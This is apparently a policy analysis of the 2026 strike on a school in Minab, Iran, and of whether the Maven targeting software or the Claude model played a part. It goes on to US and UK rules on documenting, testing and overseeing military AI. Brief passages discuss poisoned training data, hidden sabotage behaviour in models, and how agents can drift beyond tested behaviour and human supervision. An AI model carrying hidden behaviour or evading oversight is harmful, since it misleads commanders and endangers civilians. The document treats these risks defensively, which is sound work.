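A false explanation appeared within a day. On 1 March, social media accounts loyal to Iran's former royal family claimed that the Revolutionary Guard, whose naval base adjoins the school, had confessed to hitting the school by mistake. New Lines Magazine's *The Bombing of an Iranian School* reports that the supposed confession came from a pro-monarchy Telegram channel, not the Iranian state.

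President Trump also blamed Iran, which would have ruled out any role for American software in the strike. "It was done by Iran," he told reporters on 7 March, adding that Iranian weapons "have no accuracy whatsoever". When Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero asked for evidence for *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (2026), the White House pointed to Trump's later remark that other countries, including Iran, have the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* notes that only a handful of US allies have it and that Iran does not. On 9 March Trump promised to accept whatever the military's investigation found.

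Critics suspected that Claude had a part in the strike. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command was using the model for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". This was good evidence that Claude was used in the campaign, but not that it identified the school as a target. The Decoder later relayed reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. The similarity of these figures doesn't show that Claude suggested the school, because officers may have rejected some of its suggestions and taken other targets from older plans.

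On 11 March The New York Times reported a leaked preliminary finding that the United States was at fault and may have used outdated targeting data. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* and others repeated this, while The Washington Post independently confirmed American responsibility with a US official and a person familiar with the targeting. One of the Post's sources said officers had approved the building as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot target in the same area. The preliminary finding suggested that the targeting record was wrong, but did not show whether officers had reached it through Maven or through a list drawn up years earlier. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, and cautioned against assuming Maven was involved.

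Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the same day that US forces were using advanced AI tools, but added, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That would be true whether an officer studied a site for an hour or approved it in seconds. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role in the strike on the school.

A week later Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. The sources, former military officials and people familiar with "aspects" of the campaign, said the military normally selects a fixed site like this base well in advance and reviews it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, reviewers can have software compare old and new satellite pictures. It was unclear whether anyone had asked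 for this at Minab. Much of this evidence describes usual practice, so it makes human error likely but doesn't rule out a contribution from software. The headline's choice between humans and AI is also too simple, because an analyst can leave a record out of date and software can then put it in front of an officer along with hundreds of others.

heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* described roughly that combination. The German technology site reported that Claude had apparently not been decisive, but that Maven was said to have adopted the wrong classification from a database. Its account rested on media reports and an analysis published on Substack and in The Guardian, not on new witnesses. By 31 March, according to Democracy Now!, the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a part.

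### The letter from House Democrats

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats by Albergotti's count, including Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026), wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. They asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. They also asked what part AI played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal decisions throughout the war, and when people reviewed its output. They set a deadline of 20 March.

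Other members also sent letters. Senator Peters's office (2026) published one with questions about which weapons and systems the military had used and who had authorised the strike. Representative Scholten's office requested a full briefing for Congress that would cover any AI-enabled targeting.

The senators who wrote to Hegseth again in July do not mention a reply to the question about Maven, and neither do AP's reporters. Some members of Congress were not pressing for one. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that senior members of the House Armed Services Committee did not have a clear understanding of how the military was using AI in Iran. Mike Rogers, the committee's Republican chair, said, "I'm not looking for detail like that."

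### The unreleased inquiry

The military's investigators had far better access than anyone else. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that they interviewed service members involved in the strike. The investigators submitted their findings in April, according to press reports cited in a letter on the website of Senator Schiff's office (2026). Yet on 19 June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the inquiry as in its final stages. AP reported soon afterwards that Central Command was reviewing the findings. These accounts are compatible if the investigators finished in April and their superiors spent months reviewing the findings.

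Anthropic, whose model Claude is part of Maven, could not supply the missing information because it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. It knew little more than the public about Claude's role in the strike. Amodei said he did "not know exactly" how the military had used Claude, according to ScheerPost (2026).

AP published the fullest independent reconstruction more than 120 days after the strike. It drew on videos, satellite images, human rights reports and interviews, including one with a US official who knew about the inquiry. The official said that an analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier, but that the information had not spread far enough between agencies and the people who developed targets did not know. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that when Hegseth cut the office, it stopped updating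 the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that the military must not strike. The reconstruction is strong evidence of poor records and lost expertise, but it does not mention Maven or Claude.

Trump told reporters around that time that he had not read the Pentagon's report and said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." Hegseth promised to release the findings "when the appropriate time is right." In 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul.

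On 13 July, 25 senators demanded the complete report, an unclassified version, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing, all within a week. Their letter cites press reports that warnings "in the system" had marked the intelligence as outdated and that people ignored them for "expediency". This is the nearest thing to public evidence of what users saw, but it is third-hand, and the senators added "if accurate". They did not say which system they meant. A warning on Maven's screen would implicate the officer who approved the target, whereas one in a separate database might never have reached that officer.

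### The UN mission and the September leak

A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran began investigating the strike in March, according to Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school*. Le Poidevin (2026) reported on 4 March that the mission had already condemned the American and Israeli attacks as violations of the UN Charter. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes the mission's September finding of "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, so it would be hard to dismiss as biased toward Tehran.

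Anzalone writes that the mission concluded that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building, and that it rejected the idea that an attack on the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. This conclusion does not establish that American officers knew they were attacking children. They could have aimed at the building because a database called it a factory, which would fit the account of one of The Washington Post's sources. An indiscriminate attack is also a different offence from a deliberate attack on civilians. The conclusion also does not show where the target came from, since officers could have aimed at the same building from a paper list.

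Three days after the UN story, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described what the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry had reportedly found. The headline is stronger than the summary beneath it, which lists reliance on Palantir's system as one contributing factor, alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. Reliance on the software does not imply that it malfunctioned. Officers may have assumed that every site Maven showed them had passed a recent check, or they may have had doubts but no time to pursue them. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed, which would fit either explanation.

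The September account says US personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school. The official who spoke to AP said only that the military knew at once that it had struck nearby but needed time to verify Iran's claim. If the September account is right, some US personnel knew about the school a week before Trump blamed Iran.

In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the inquiry's findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon still had not released them. So at the start of December, everything the public knew about the inquiry's view of Maven came from leaks.

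### What outsiders can establish

Outside investigators have learned the most about the building and the weapon. The Washington Post and experts it consulted used satellite images to show that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, that there were separate entrances by early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings, so an analyst who looked could have found it.

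The investigative group Bellingcat examined a video of a Tomahawk landing beside the school. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero explain that its researchers matched trees, walls and power poles to satellite pictures, used shadows to check the time of day, and looked for signs that AI had generated the footage. The video does not show the missile that hit the school, so Bellingcat had to infer that the two missiles were part of the same attack. The New York Times found a US Defense Department code on missile fragments in pictures from Iran's state broadcaster. This evidence calls for caution because Iran controlled the fragments, but no other country in the war has Tomahawks, and the leaked American finding also indicates an American strike.

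Outsiders had more trouble establishing times and numbers. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10.45 a.m., but a father told The Washington Post that he reached the school around 11.20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. On 3 March an Iranian judicial news agency announced that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, 66 boys and 54 girls, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The figures for boys and girls add up to 120. By this count, boys also attended what many reports call a girls' school. Airwars later counted 123 dead children, a more reliable figure because it identified each child.

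None of this evidence shows what an American officer saw. Suppose an officer's screen describes the building as a naval facility, with a warning that nobody has reviewed the entry for years, and the officer clicks past the warning. Or suppose a software fault hides the warning, and the officer reasonably assumes the entry is current. In both cases, the same ship receives the same coordinates, and the missile leaves the same crater and fragments. Nobody could tell from the rubble whether the Pentagon needed better training or more time for checks, as in the first case, or a software correction, as in the second.

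An officer's beliefs are even harder to recover. A recording of the screen could show that the warning appeared for four seconds, but investigators would have to ask the officer whether they read it and whether they thought someone else had already dealt with it.

### A system card that other states could read

A confidence-building measure is a step that rival states take to make their conduct easier to predict, such as announcing a military exercise in advance. A published system card for military software could serve the same purpose. A card for Maven might include a passage like this one, in which every detail is invented:

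Maven suggests fixed sites from an existing target database and shows the date of each site's last review. It does not check whether a site's use has changed since then. In a trial, testers mixed 200 outdated entries with 1,800 current ones, and officers rejected 130 of the outdated ones.

A diplomat in Geneva or Tehran who had this card could have seen in early March, before anyone leaked the preliminary finding, that an outdated record was a plausible cause. Probasco and colleagues argue for publishing some incident reports partly on similar grounds. The card still would not have shown what happened at Minab. It might also have embarrassed the Pentagon, which could hardly have called the error unforeseeable after publishing that officers missed 70 of 200 outdated entries. Governments therefore have a motive to admit very little in the cards they publish.

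Enemies could exploit a card that disclosed Maven's weaknesses. If they knew that Maven did not notice changes in a building's use, they might move a headquarters into a former clinic. But they would gain little from learning that American records go out of date, because armies already have good reason to leave known bases when war approaches. A card that described which camouflage defeats the image recognition would help them far more. The Pentagon could publish which conditions it had and had not tested, and show the error rates only to people with security clearances.

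Without the rates, though, outsiders would find the card even harder to verify. A rival state cannot run Maven to check its card, as customers can with a commercial model, and the armed force may be using a later version than the card describes. Results in war are also a weak check. Suppose a card claimed that the military misidentifies at most one target in 1,000. O'Connor reports 13,000 targets struck in the first month, so the claim would allow for about 13 mistakes, and the strike on the school would not be enough to refute it. If mistakes occur independently, outsiders would have to document about 20 before chance became an unlikely explanation, because 20 or more would occur only about 4 per cent of the time when the average is 13.

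### Logs for investigators, reports for legislators

An independent inquiry could examine the strike itself. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. The pause would be the hardest part for a military at war to accept. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and without it officers would have to return to slower methods, which also produce errors. But auditors could work without a pause if the military preserved the logs, the software version and the history of the database entry, and let them interview users before press accounts influenced their memories.

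The entry's history would also show who should have corrected it. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the target database, gives each site a number and assigns an office to maintain the information about that site. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the agency or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for maintaining this site's information.

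After the Patriot system failed at Dhahran, Congress's audit agency published a table of the clock errors while the Army still used the system. The Army had already corrected the software, so the table was of little use to an enemy. After the Minab strike, the Pentagon could likewise correct other outdated entries before publishing how the error passed through its checks.

Reporting to legislators in closed session would avoid much of the secrecy problem, because a committee could learn whether Maven had suggested the school without anyone releasing the target database. But its members would depend on the Pentagon's account unless they could also see the logs, and Rogers's remark suggests that some would not ask, though others would. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told AP that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected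 a full report. The public would still learn little if members could not repeat what they heard, which is a good reason for the senators' request for an unclassified version as well.

Regular reports could also cover errors that never become news. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, and that this matters more than whether a human or a machine gave it.

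| Question about Minab | Disclosure that would have answered it | First readers |
|---|---|---|
| Did Maven or Claude suggest the school, or did it come from an older list? | Log of suggestions, with the origin of each target | Independent inquiry, then legislators in closed session |
| Does Maven normally show the age of a record? | System card | The public and other states |
| Did it show the age of this record on 28 February? | Log of what the screen displayed | Independent inquiry |
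| Did the officers notice a warning, and what did they think it meant? | Interviews, compared with the log | Independent inquiry |
| Which office should have corrected the entry? | The entry's history of changes | Independent inquiry, then the public in an unclassified version |
| Had anyone tested Maven with outdated records? | Test results in the system card | The public for the conditions, legislators for the error rates |
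| How many other outdated entries remain? | Regular reports on corrections | Legislators in closed session |

Several of these answers require logs that nobody has lost or edited. In 2003 the Patriot battalion's recorders were not working when its missiles killed an American pilot. The Pentagon could guard against later editing by computing a hash of each log file on the day of a strike and depositing it with a court or a congressional committee. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character does. A properly made hash would reveal nothing about the target, but investigators could recompute it years later to confirm that they had the original file. They would still have to check whether the software had recorded everything the officer saw.

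## United States rules for the records that accompany a military AI system

A hash can protect a log from later editing only if someone has kept the log. US rules on such records are spread across a directive on weapons, a set of ethical principles, individual agencies' schemes and, since June 2026, a presidential memorandum. The rules are strictest for weapons that select their own targets and much looser for software that recommends targets to people.

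### Weapons that select their own targets

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The new version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. A weapon counts as autonomous even if a person watches it and can stop it, so Patriot's automatic mode fits the definition. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

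Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The main exemption is for weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against objects such as incoming missiles while a person supervises. A Patriot battery guarding an air base would probably qualify. Pentagon purchasing rules are supposed to require a written record of why a weapon was exempt. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

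The testing section of *DoDD 3000.09* applies whether or not a weapon needs that review. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody designed. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. If the system changes after its first operational trials, testers check that its safety features still work and look for new operating states, such as searching, tracking or being ready to fire. A change in how the weapon moves from one state to another may require new trials of the whole system.

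The directive calls a description of these moves a state transition matrix. For the Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, one line could have read "automatic mode, launcher goes from standby to ready: fires at any current target". Under the directive, the matrix is a tool for testers, but the rules on displays address the danger that crews will not know what it describes. A display must clearly indicate which actions operators need to perform and which the system will perform, and give feedback on the system's status. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

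The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators know what the weapon can do, and to keep reviewing training so that operators and commanders understand its limits in realistic conditions. For weapons under senior review, the three officials verify this before fielding. Patriot's evaluators could only notify the commands in charge of training, so making training a condition of fielding is an improvement. But a weapon exempt from the review, as Patriot probably would be, doesn't get the officials' check. The directive also doesn't specify a document that tells crews the weapon's known limits, so a service could rely on a course, a manual or a card.

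The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. That presumably excludes Maven and the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research group CSIS, argues that the definition should extend to the software that commands weapons, because the decision to strike is made there. Its proposed wording still covers only software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A program that recommends a school as a target to an officer, who then approves it, would not clearly meet that test.

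Officials have described the directive to the public as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that, under the directive, a person has "always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous systems. But the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that acts without further involvement from an operator. A person may have exercised that judgement hours before the weapon uses force, when deciding where and when to switch it on.

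The 2023 text is apparently still current. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs American legislators, listed January 2023 as the date of the latest update. President Trump then ordered a new version within 90 days of 5 June, or by 3 September, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued one. Outsiders also know little about how the Pentagon applies the existing version. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have been through the review.

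### What "traceable" means

In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it is developed and operated. The principle mentions auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

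This documentation describes how the developer built a system, not where a particular answer came from. The chatbot in the cargo ship case could have had complete documentation of its training and still produced a claim about nuclear components that nobody could trace to a source. Commanders need both kinds of record. The words "relevant" and "appropriate" also don't specify what each person should receive. A tester might need the training data, while a commander needs one page on where the system fails, and the principle does not specify who must write that page.

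The principle applies to weapons for as long as the 2023 directive is in force, because the directive incorporates all five principles. Whether it still applies to other military AI is less certain. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth's January order that suppliers accept "any lawful use" implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints. Trump's June memorandum neither repeals nor reaffirms the principles, but it orders agencies to align their AI policies with its own.

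The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, published in November 2023, was meant to turn the principles into practical steps. It leads a project team through questions about risks, data and testing at each stage of development. Its present status is unclear. The toolkit was always voluntary, so a project could stop using it without anyone cancelling it.

### What belongs on a card, and who can check it

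A military model card that served the directive and the traceable principle would need roughly the fields below. The entries are invented and describe a truck detector like the one discussed earlier.

| Field | Sample entry | Who can check it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 4, released 2 March | Integrator, against the installed software |
| Intended use | Marking trucks in drone pictures for a person to review | Commander, against the planned mission |
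| Training data | 60,000 pictures from two desert sites in summer | Developer; testers only if the contract gives them access |
| Test results | Clear daylight: found 950 of 1,000 trucks, wrongly marked 20 of 1,000 empty pictures | Testers, by repeating the trial |
| Known limits | No results for fog, snow or darkness | Testers, with new trials; operators, from errors they see |
| Settings | Alert when the score is above 0.6 | Integrator, in the finished system |
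| Display | Shows the score and the picture's age; no warning about unfamiliar input | Operator, on the screen |
| Control | Developer supplies updates; only the unit's administrator can install them | Administrator, from access records |
| Expiry | Retest after any change to the model or the settings | Testers, from the history of changes |

No single party can verify the whole card. The developer cannot see which score the integrator chose for alerts, and the operator cannot see the training data. Outside observers can check almost nothing unless somebody publishes the card, and even then they can only compare it with the system's visible effects.

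Training data is the hardest entry to verify. Testers can repeat a trial, but they cannot tell from a finished model exactly which pictures it was trained on, and suppliers often treat that information as a trade secret.

### The Army's bill of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of a program's components. If someone finds a flaw in one component, buyers can search their lists for every program that contains that component. In 2023 the US Army suggested an AI bill of materials, which would add items such as an outline of the training data.

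The Army wanted the list mainly for security. Officials feared that an intruder could hide malicious code in a model, or corrupt its training data so that the model made dangerous mistakes. Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, called the list "critical" in August 2023, according to Breaking Defense. But suppliers feared that a detailed list would give away their intellectual property. Bang said the Army had no intention of reverse-engineering their products, but yielded to their objections.

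C4ISRNET's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (2024) reported in April that the Army might ask for an "AI summary card" instead of an AI bill of materials. The card would give some statistics about the algorithm and its intended use. Bang said it was less detailed and not "necessarily as threatening to industry".

If the Army later learned that somebody had tampered with a public collection of vehicle pictures, an official with bills of materials could search for the collection's name and find the affected models in minutes. An official with only summary cards would have to ask every supplier and wait for answers while units kept using the models. Summary cards do much less for the problem that had worried the Army, though they might help operators more, because few operators need a list of datasets.

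A bill of materials would have had weaknesses too. For a large language model, an entry such as "text from public websites" covers billions of pages without identifying any. The Army would also have had trouble proving that a supplier's list was complete. As a compromise, suppliers could deposit detailed lists with an independent body, which would search them only when someone discovered a problem. That would protect most trade secrets and still allow a recall.

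The Army planned to rely more on its own testing. Its Project Linchpin was to give staff a government-controlled environment in which to check commercial algorithms and retrain them on military data. By April 2024, Booz Allen Hamilton and Red Hat had contracts worth up to $2 million in total to develop tools for vetting AI. Such testing does not depend on the supplier's word but, as with the fears about sabotage of Claude, it might never include the one situation that triggers hidden behaviour. A list of training data would at least give testers an idea of where to look.

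### Accrediting image models

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial pictures and manages the development of Maven's image recognition. In August 2024 it announced a pilot for accrediting AI models that work with such pictures. In DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the agency's director, said that a wrong identification might require "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation". He hoped the pilot would eventually lead to common standards for everyone who develops such models for the Pentagon.

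According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's procedures for developing and testing models. This is more like inspecting a laboratory than repeating one of its experiments. Accreditation gives an integrator good reason to trust the developer's figure of 95 per cent, but the integrator still needs the card to learn that the figure applies only to clear weather.

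MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI, Whitworth says* reports that the agency wrote formal evaluation criteria, created a standard model card and accredited two models, one belonging to Maven and the other to a partner in the intelligence community. The announcement seems to come from a speech on 21 May 2025, almost nine months after the launch, recorded in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). Two models is a small result, though the agency had to write the criteria first. The result also does not show whether accredited models make fewer mistakes in use. To find out, the agency would have to compare their errors with those of similar models that had not been through the process.

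ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that by May 2026 NGA was inviting companies to submit image models to a 90-day process. Companies with accredited models could have an advantage in competing for contracts. This may explain why NGA's pilot expanded while the Army's plan shrank, since the Army asked suppliers to give up information they considered valuable and offered little in return.

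Accreditation of an image model covers only one part of a targeting system. If the leaked accounts of the Minab strike are right, the main fault was an outdated database entry. Even an excellent image model would have helped only if somebody had used it to compare the entry with a recent picture.

### Thirty days and a waiver board

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 sets a much faster pace than NGA's. Kane and Chaudhry explain that it requires the Pentagon to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, but leaves guidance on how to do this for later. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute.

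Directive 3000.09 and the five principles are Pentagon policies, so the board's power may extend to them. The public does not know whether the board has waived any of the directive's tests. If a list of waivers were public, with secret details removed, a commander's legal adviser or a legislator would at least know to ask which trials had not taken place.

Congress can put a requirement out of the board's reach by making it law. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. A Senate bill for the following year would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, NOTUS reported in June. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. The bill had not yet reached the Senate floor.

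The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, orders agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to update their purchasing procedures within 120 days. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon had demanded similar protection during its dispute with Anthropic.

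Standard testing methods were also due within 120 days, by 3 October, for review before any publication. A curriculum to teach staff the capabilities and limitations of current AI was due by the same date. If agencies carry out these orders well, testers at different offices could report results in the same form, and officers would be more likely to understand them.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum does not name an office responsible for assurance or direct money to it. The first objection is only partly fair. The memorandum assigns the testing methods and a risk strategy to named officials, but it puts nobody in charge of assurance as a whole. Its planned AI test range also depends on funding from Congress. Kane and Chaudhry attribute a one-month deadline for new models to the memorandum, but its published text contains no such deadline. The 30-day deadline comes from the January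 strategy.

The terms the memorandum defines would make useful headings for a card. Reliability is the ability to perform as required "under given conditions", while robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended conditions. The truck detector's data sheet gave a figure for reliability in clear weather but none for robustness.

The memorandum is weaker on errors that users find after deployment. It defines "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions, but the orders in the public text never use the term. The public text does not specifically require a unit that notices a repeated mistake to tell the developer or other units. The classified annex that the memorandum calls for might require this.

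### How an update makes a card false

A card describes the version that testers tried. When the developer replaces that version, the card can become wrong even if the new version is better by the developer's main measure.

In this invented example, an operator receives 500 drone pictures an hour, and 20 of them show a truck. Version 5 of the detector finds slightly more trucks than version 4, but wrongly marks more of the pictures without trucks.

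| | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks found | 95% | 97% |
| Empty pictures wrongly marked | 2% | 9% |
| Correct alerts per hour | 19 | 19.4 |
| False alerts per hour | 9.6 | 43.2 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 66% | 31% |

The developer can truthfully advertise version 5 as better at finding trucks. But an operator who still has the old card will expect about two in three alerts to be right, although fewer than one in three now are. The operator may send patrols after trucks that are not there, or learn to ignore the alerts and miss a real truck. An integrator could cause the same problem without changing the model, by lowering the score needed to trigger an alert.

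American rules set different thresholds for when a change to a system requires action. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate tests of changes made to a weapon after its first operational trials, but it requires a new senior review only if the weapon differs substantially from the approved one. The June memorandum requires the government's approval for "material" modifications but does not define "material". A developer who sees version 5 as a small improvement might not consider it material, but its operator probably would.

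A simpler rule would tie each card to one version and one set of settings. The software could compare the card with the installed version and its settings, and display "no valid card" if they differ. The commander could then go back to the old version, wait for new tests or accept the risk knowingly.

New tests take time, however. If a developer releases a version every two months, an accreditation that takes 90 days will end after the next version is out. NGA's focus on procedures may help, because a developer's procedures can stay the same through several versions. Accreditation could then remain valid as long as those procedures include retesting and the developer issues a new card for each version. The 30-day rule concerns leading general-purpose models, not NGA's image models, but general-purpose models are harder to test because people use them for so many tasks.

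New tests also need staff, and in May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave the office of the director of operational test and evaluation with about half its people. Under Directive 3000.09, that office sets standards for realistic trials, decides which changes need further testing and approves test plans for major programmes. Automated tests can do some of the work, and are good at checking whether a new version still finds trucks in a fixed set of pictures, but a person has to notice that the unit has moved to a place with different trucks.

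### Agents that change between updates

Some systems, such as AI agents, can stop matching the descriptions in their cards even without an update. An AI agent combines a model with tools, memory and a program that lets it work through a task in many steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

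In August, Richard and colleagues examined how far existing methods could support a promise of this kind. They found that established testing methods rest on eight assumptions that hold less well for AI agents. For example, testers assume that they can set bounds on what a system might do, that it will behave in use as it did in the trial, that parts tested separately will work the same way together, and that a person can supervise the system.

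The second of these assumptions can fail when an agent has memory. A planning agent might note in March that a bridge is closed. If engineers reopened the bridge in April, the agent could still be sending convoys the long way round in June, while a freshly installed copy would use the bridge. Both copies would have the same version number and card, but testers who tried only the fresh copy would never see the detour.

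Richard and colleagues conclude that even when an agent has passed its tests and its paperwork is complete, there may not be good grounds to predict what it will do in the field. They think testers can still support narrower claims, such as how an agent performs within a defined mission, whether it obeys rules that software can enforce, and how much its answers vary between runs. A card for the planning agent might therefore read "tested on supply routes in one region, 50 runs per problem, memory cleared every week". Some evidence will come only from use, so the decision to field an agent has to be renewed as that evidence arrives.

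The study leaves out ordinary machine learning and chatbots that answer a single question without retaining context, so its findings do not apply to the truck detector. It relies on documented practices and interviews, which may miss classified methods. Richard and colleagues identify supervision as a problem but do not assess it, because that would require experiments on people and a stable measure of the agent's performance.

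That is a large gap because the Pentagon's public assurances depend heavily on human supervision. Witnesses told Congress at a September hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions involving AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A card could accurately list the agent's test results without showing whether the officer who approves its plans can tell good plans from bad ones.

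### Whether the records are worth the delay

People who want faster adoption argue that delay also does harm. According to CSIS's analysis, "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is learning from every use of autonomous systems in Ukraine. Its evidence is a little inconsistent, since it describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous but also states that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy. The argument doesn't require full autonomy, though, because an armed force that uses a system every day will discover faults that laboratory tests miss, and soldiers may die before a better tool is approved.

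Rules can also go out of date before they take effect. Mike Rounds, the Republican senator who wanted a fuller report on Minab, told NOTUS that a new policy on AI may be outdated within six months. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the 30-day rule, agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago.

Kane and Chaudhry reply that hurried testing can slow adoption. If nobody has found out where a model fails, its operators will discover the failures themselves, stop trusting it and work around it. They also point out that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has made no statement about their progress. This suggests that the projects needed more than permission to move fast, though it does not prove that poor testing caused the delay.

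Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, warned in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June that if a badly tested weapon killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. He added that an enemy might try to provoke such an accident by deceiving the weapon. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, is less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first, and that the existing text was written to adapt to new technology.

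The two sides are closer on testing than the deadlines make them appear. CSIS wants the military to experiment in its own exercises and to study after each mission how a system behaved and where it failed. Those exercises could supply the results that cards now lack. The Pentagon could also apply the 30-day deadline to access to a new model rather than to every use of it. Staff might search regulations with the new model within a month, while officers choosing targets kept the previous version until testers had issued a card for the new one.

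## The British directive on dependable AI and the use of safety cases

The Pentagon's principle of traceability covers what its own "relevant personnel" should understand about an AI system, while Britain's equivalent also covers "commercial suppliers, allied forces and civilians". The British principle is one of five ethical principles in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). *Understanding for AI in UK Defence*, a training card made with the ministry's research laboratory, reproduces it in full. Depending on their role, defence staff may need to know a system's purpose, where they should not use it and how it might fail. The ministry rules out complete openness, but holds that public consent and collaboration depend on "context-specific shared understanding".

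An allied pilot, for example, might need to know which flight paths a British air defence system could mistake for a missile's. A civilian might only want to know whether a person approves each launch. The principle includes no way to check whether either has understood.

### Who signs, and for what

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024; Joint Service Publication 936, or JSP 936) turns the principles into duties for the ministry's staff. "Must" marks a compulsory step and "should" a recommended one. The directive applies to image recognition, planning software and language models that handle personnel matters, but not to search engines, or to office assistants when their output carries little risk. Its cover note describes much of it as an "ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to plan how they will. The ministry promised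 a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026, but there is no public sign of a revised text.

Each large organisation within the ministry, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Every year the organisation's executive board must send a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk.

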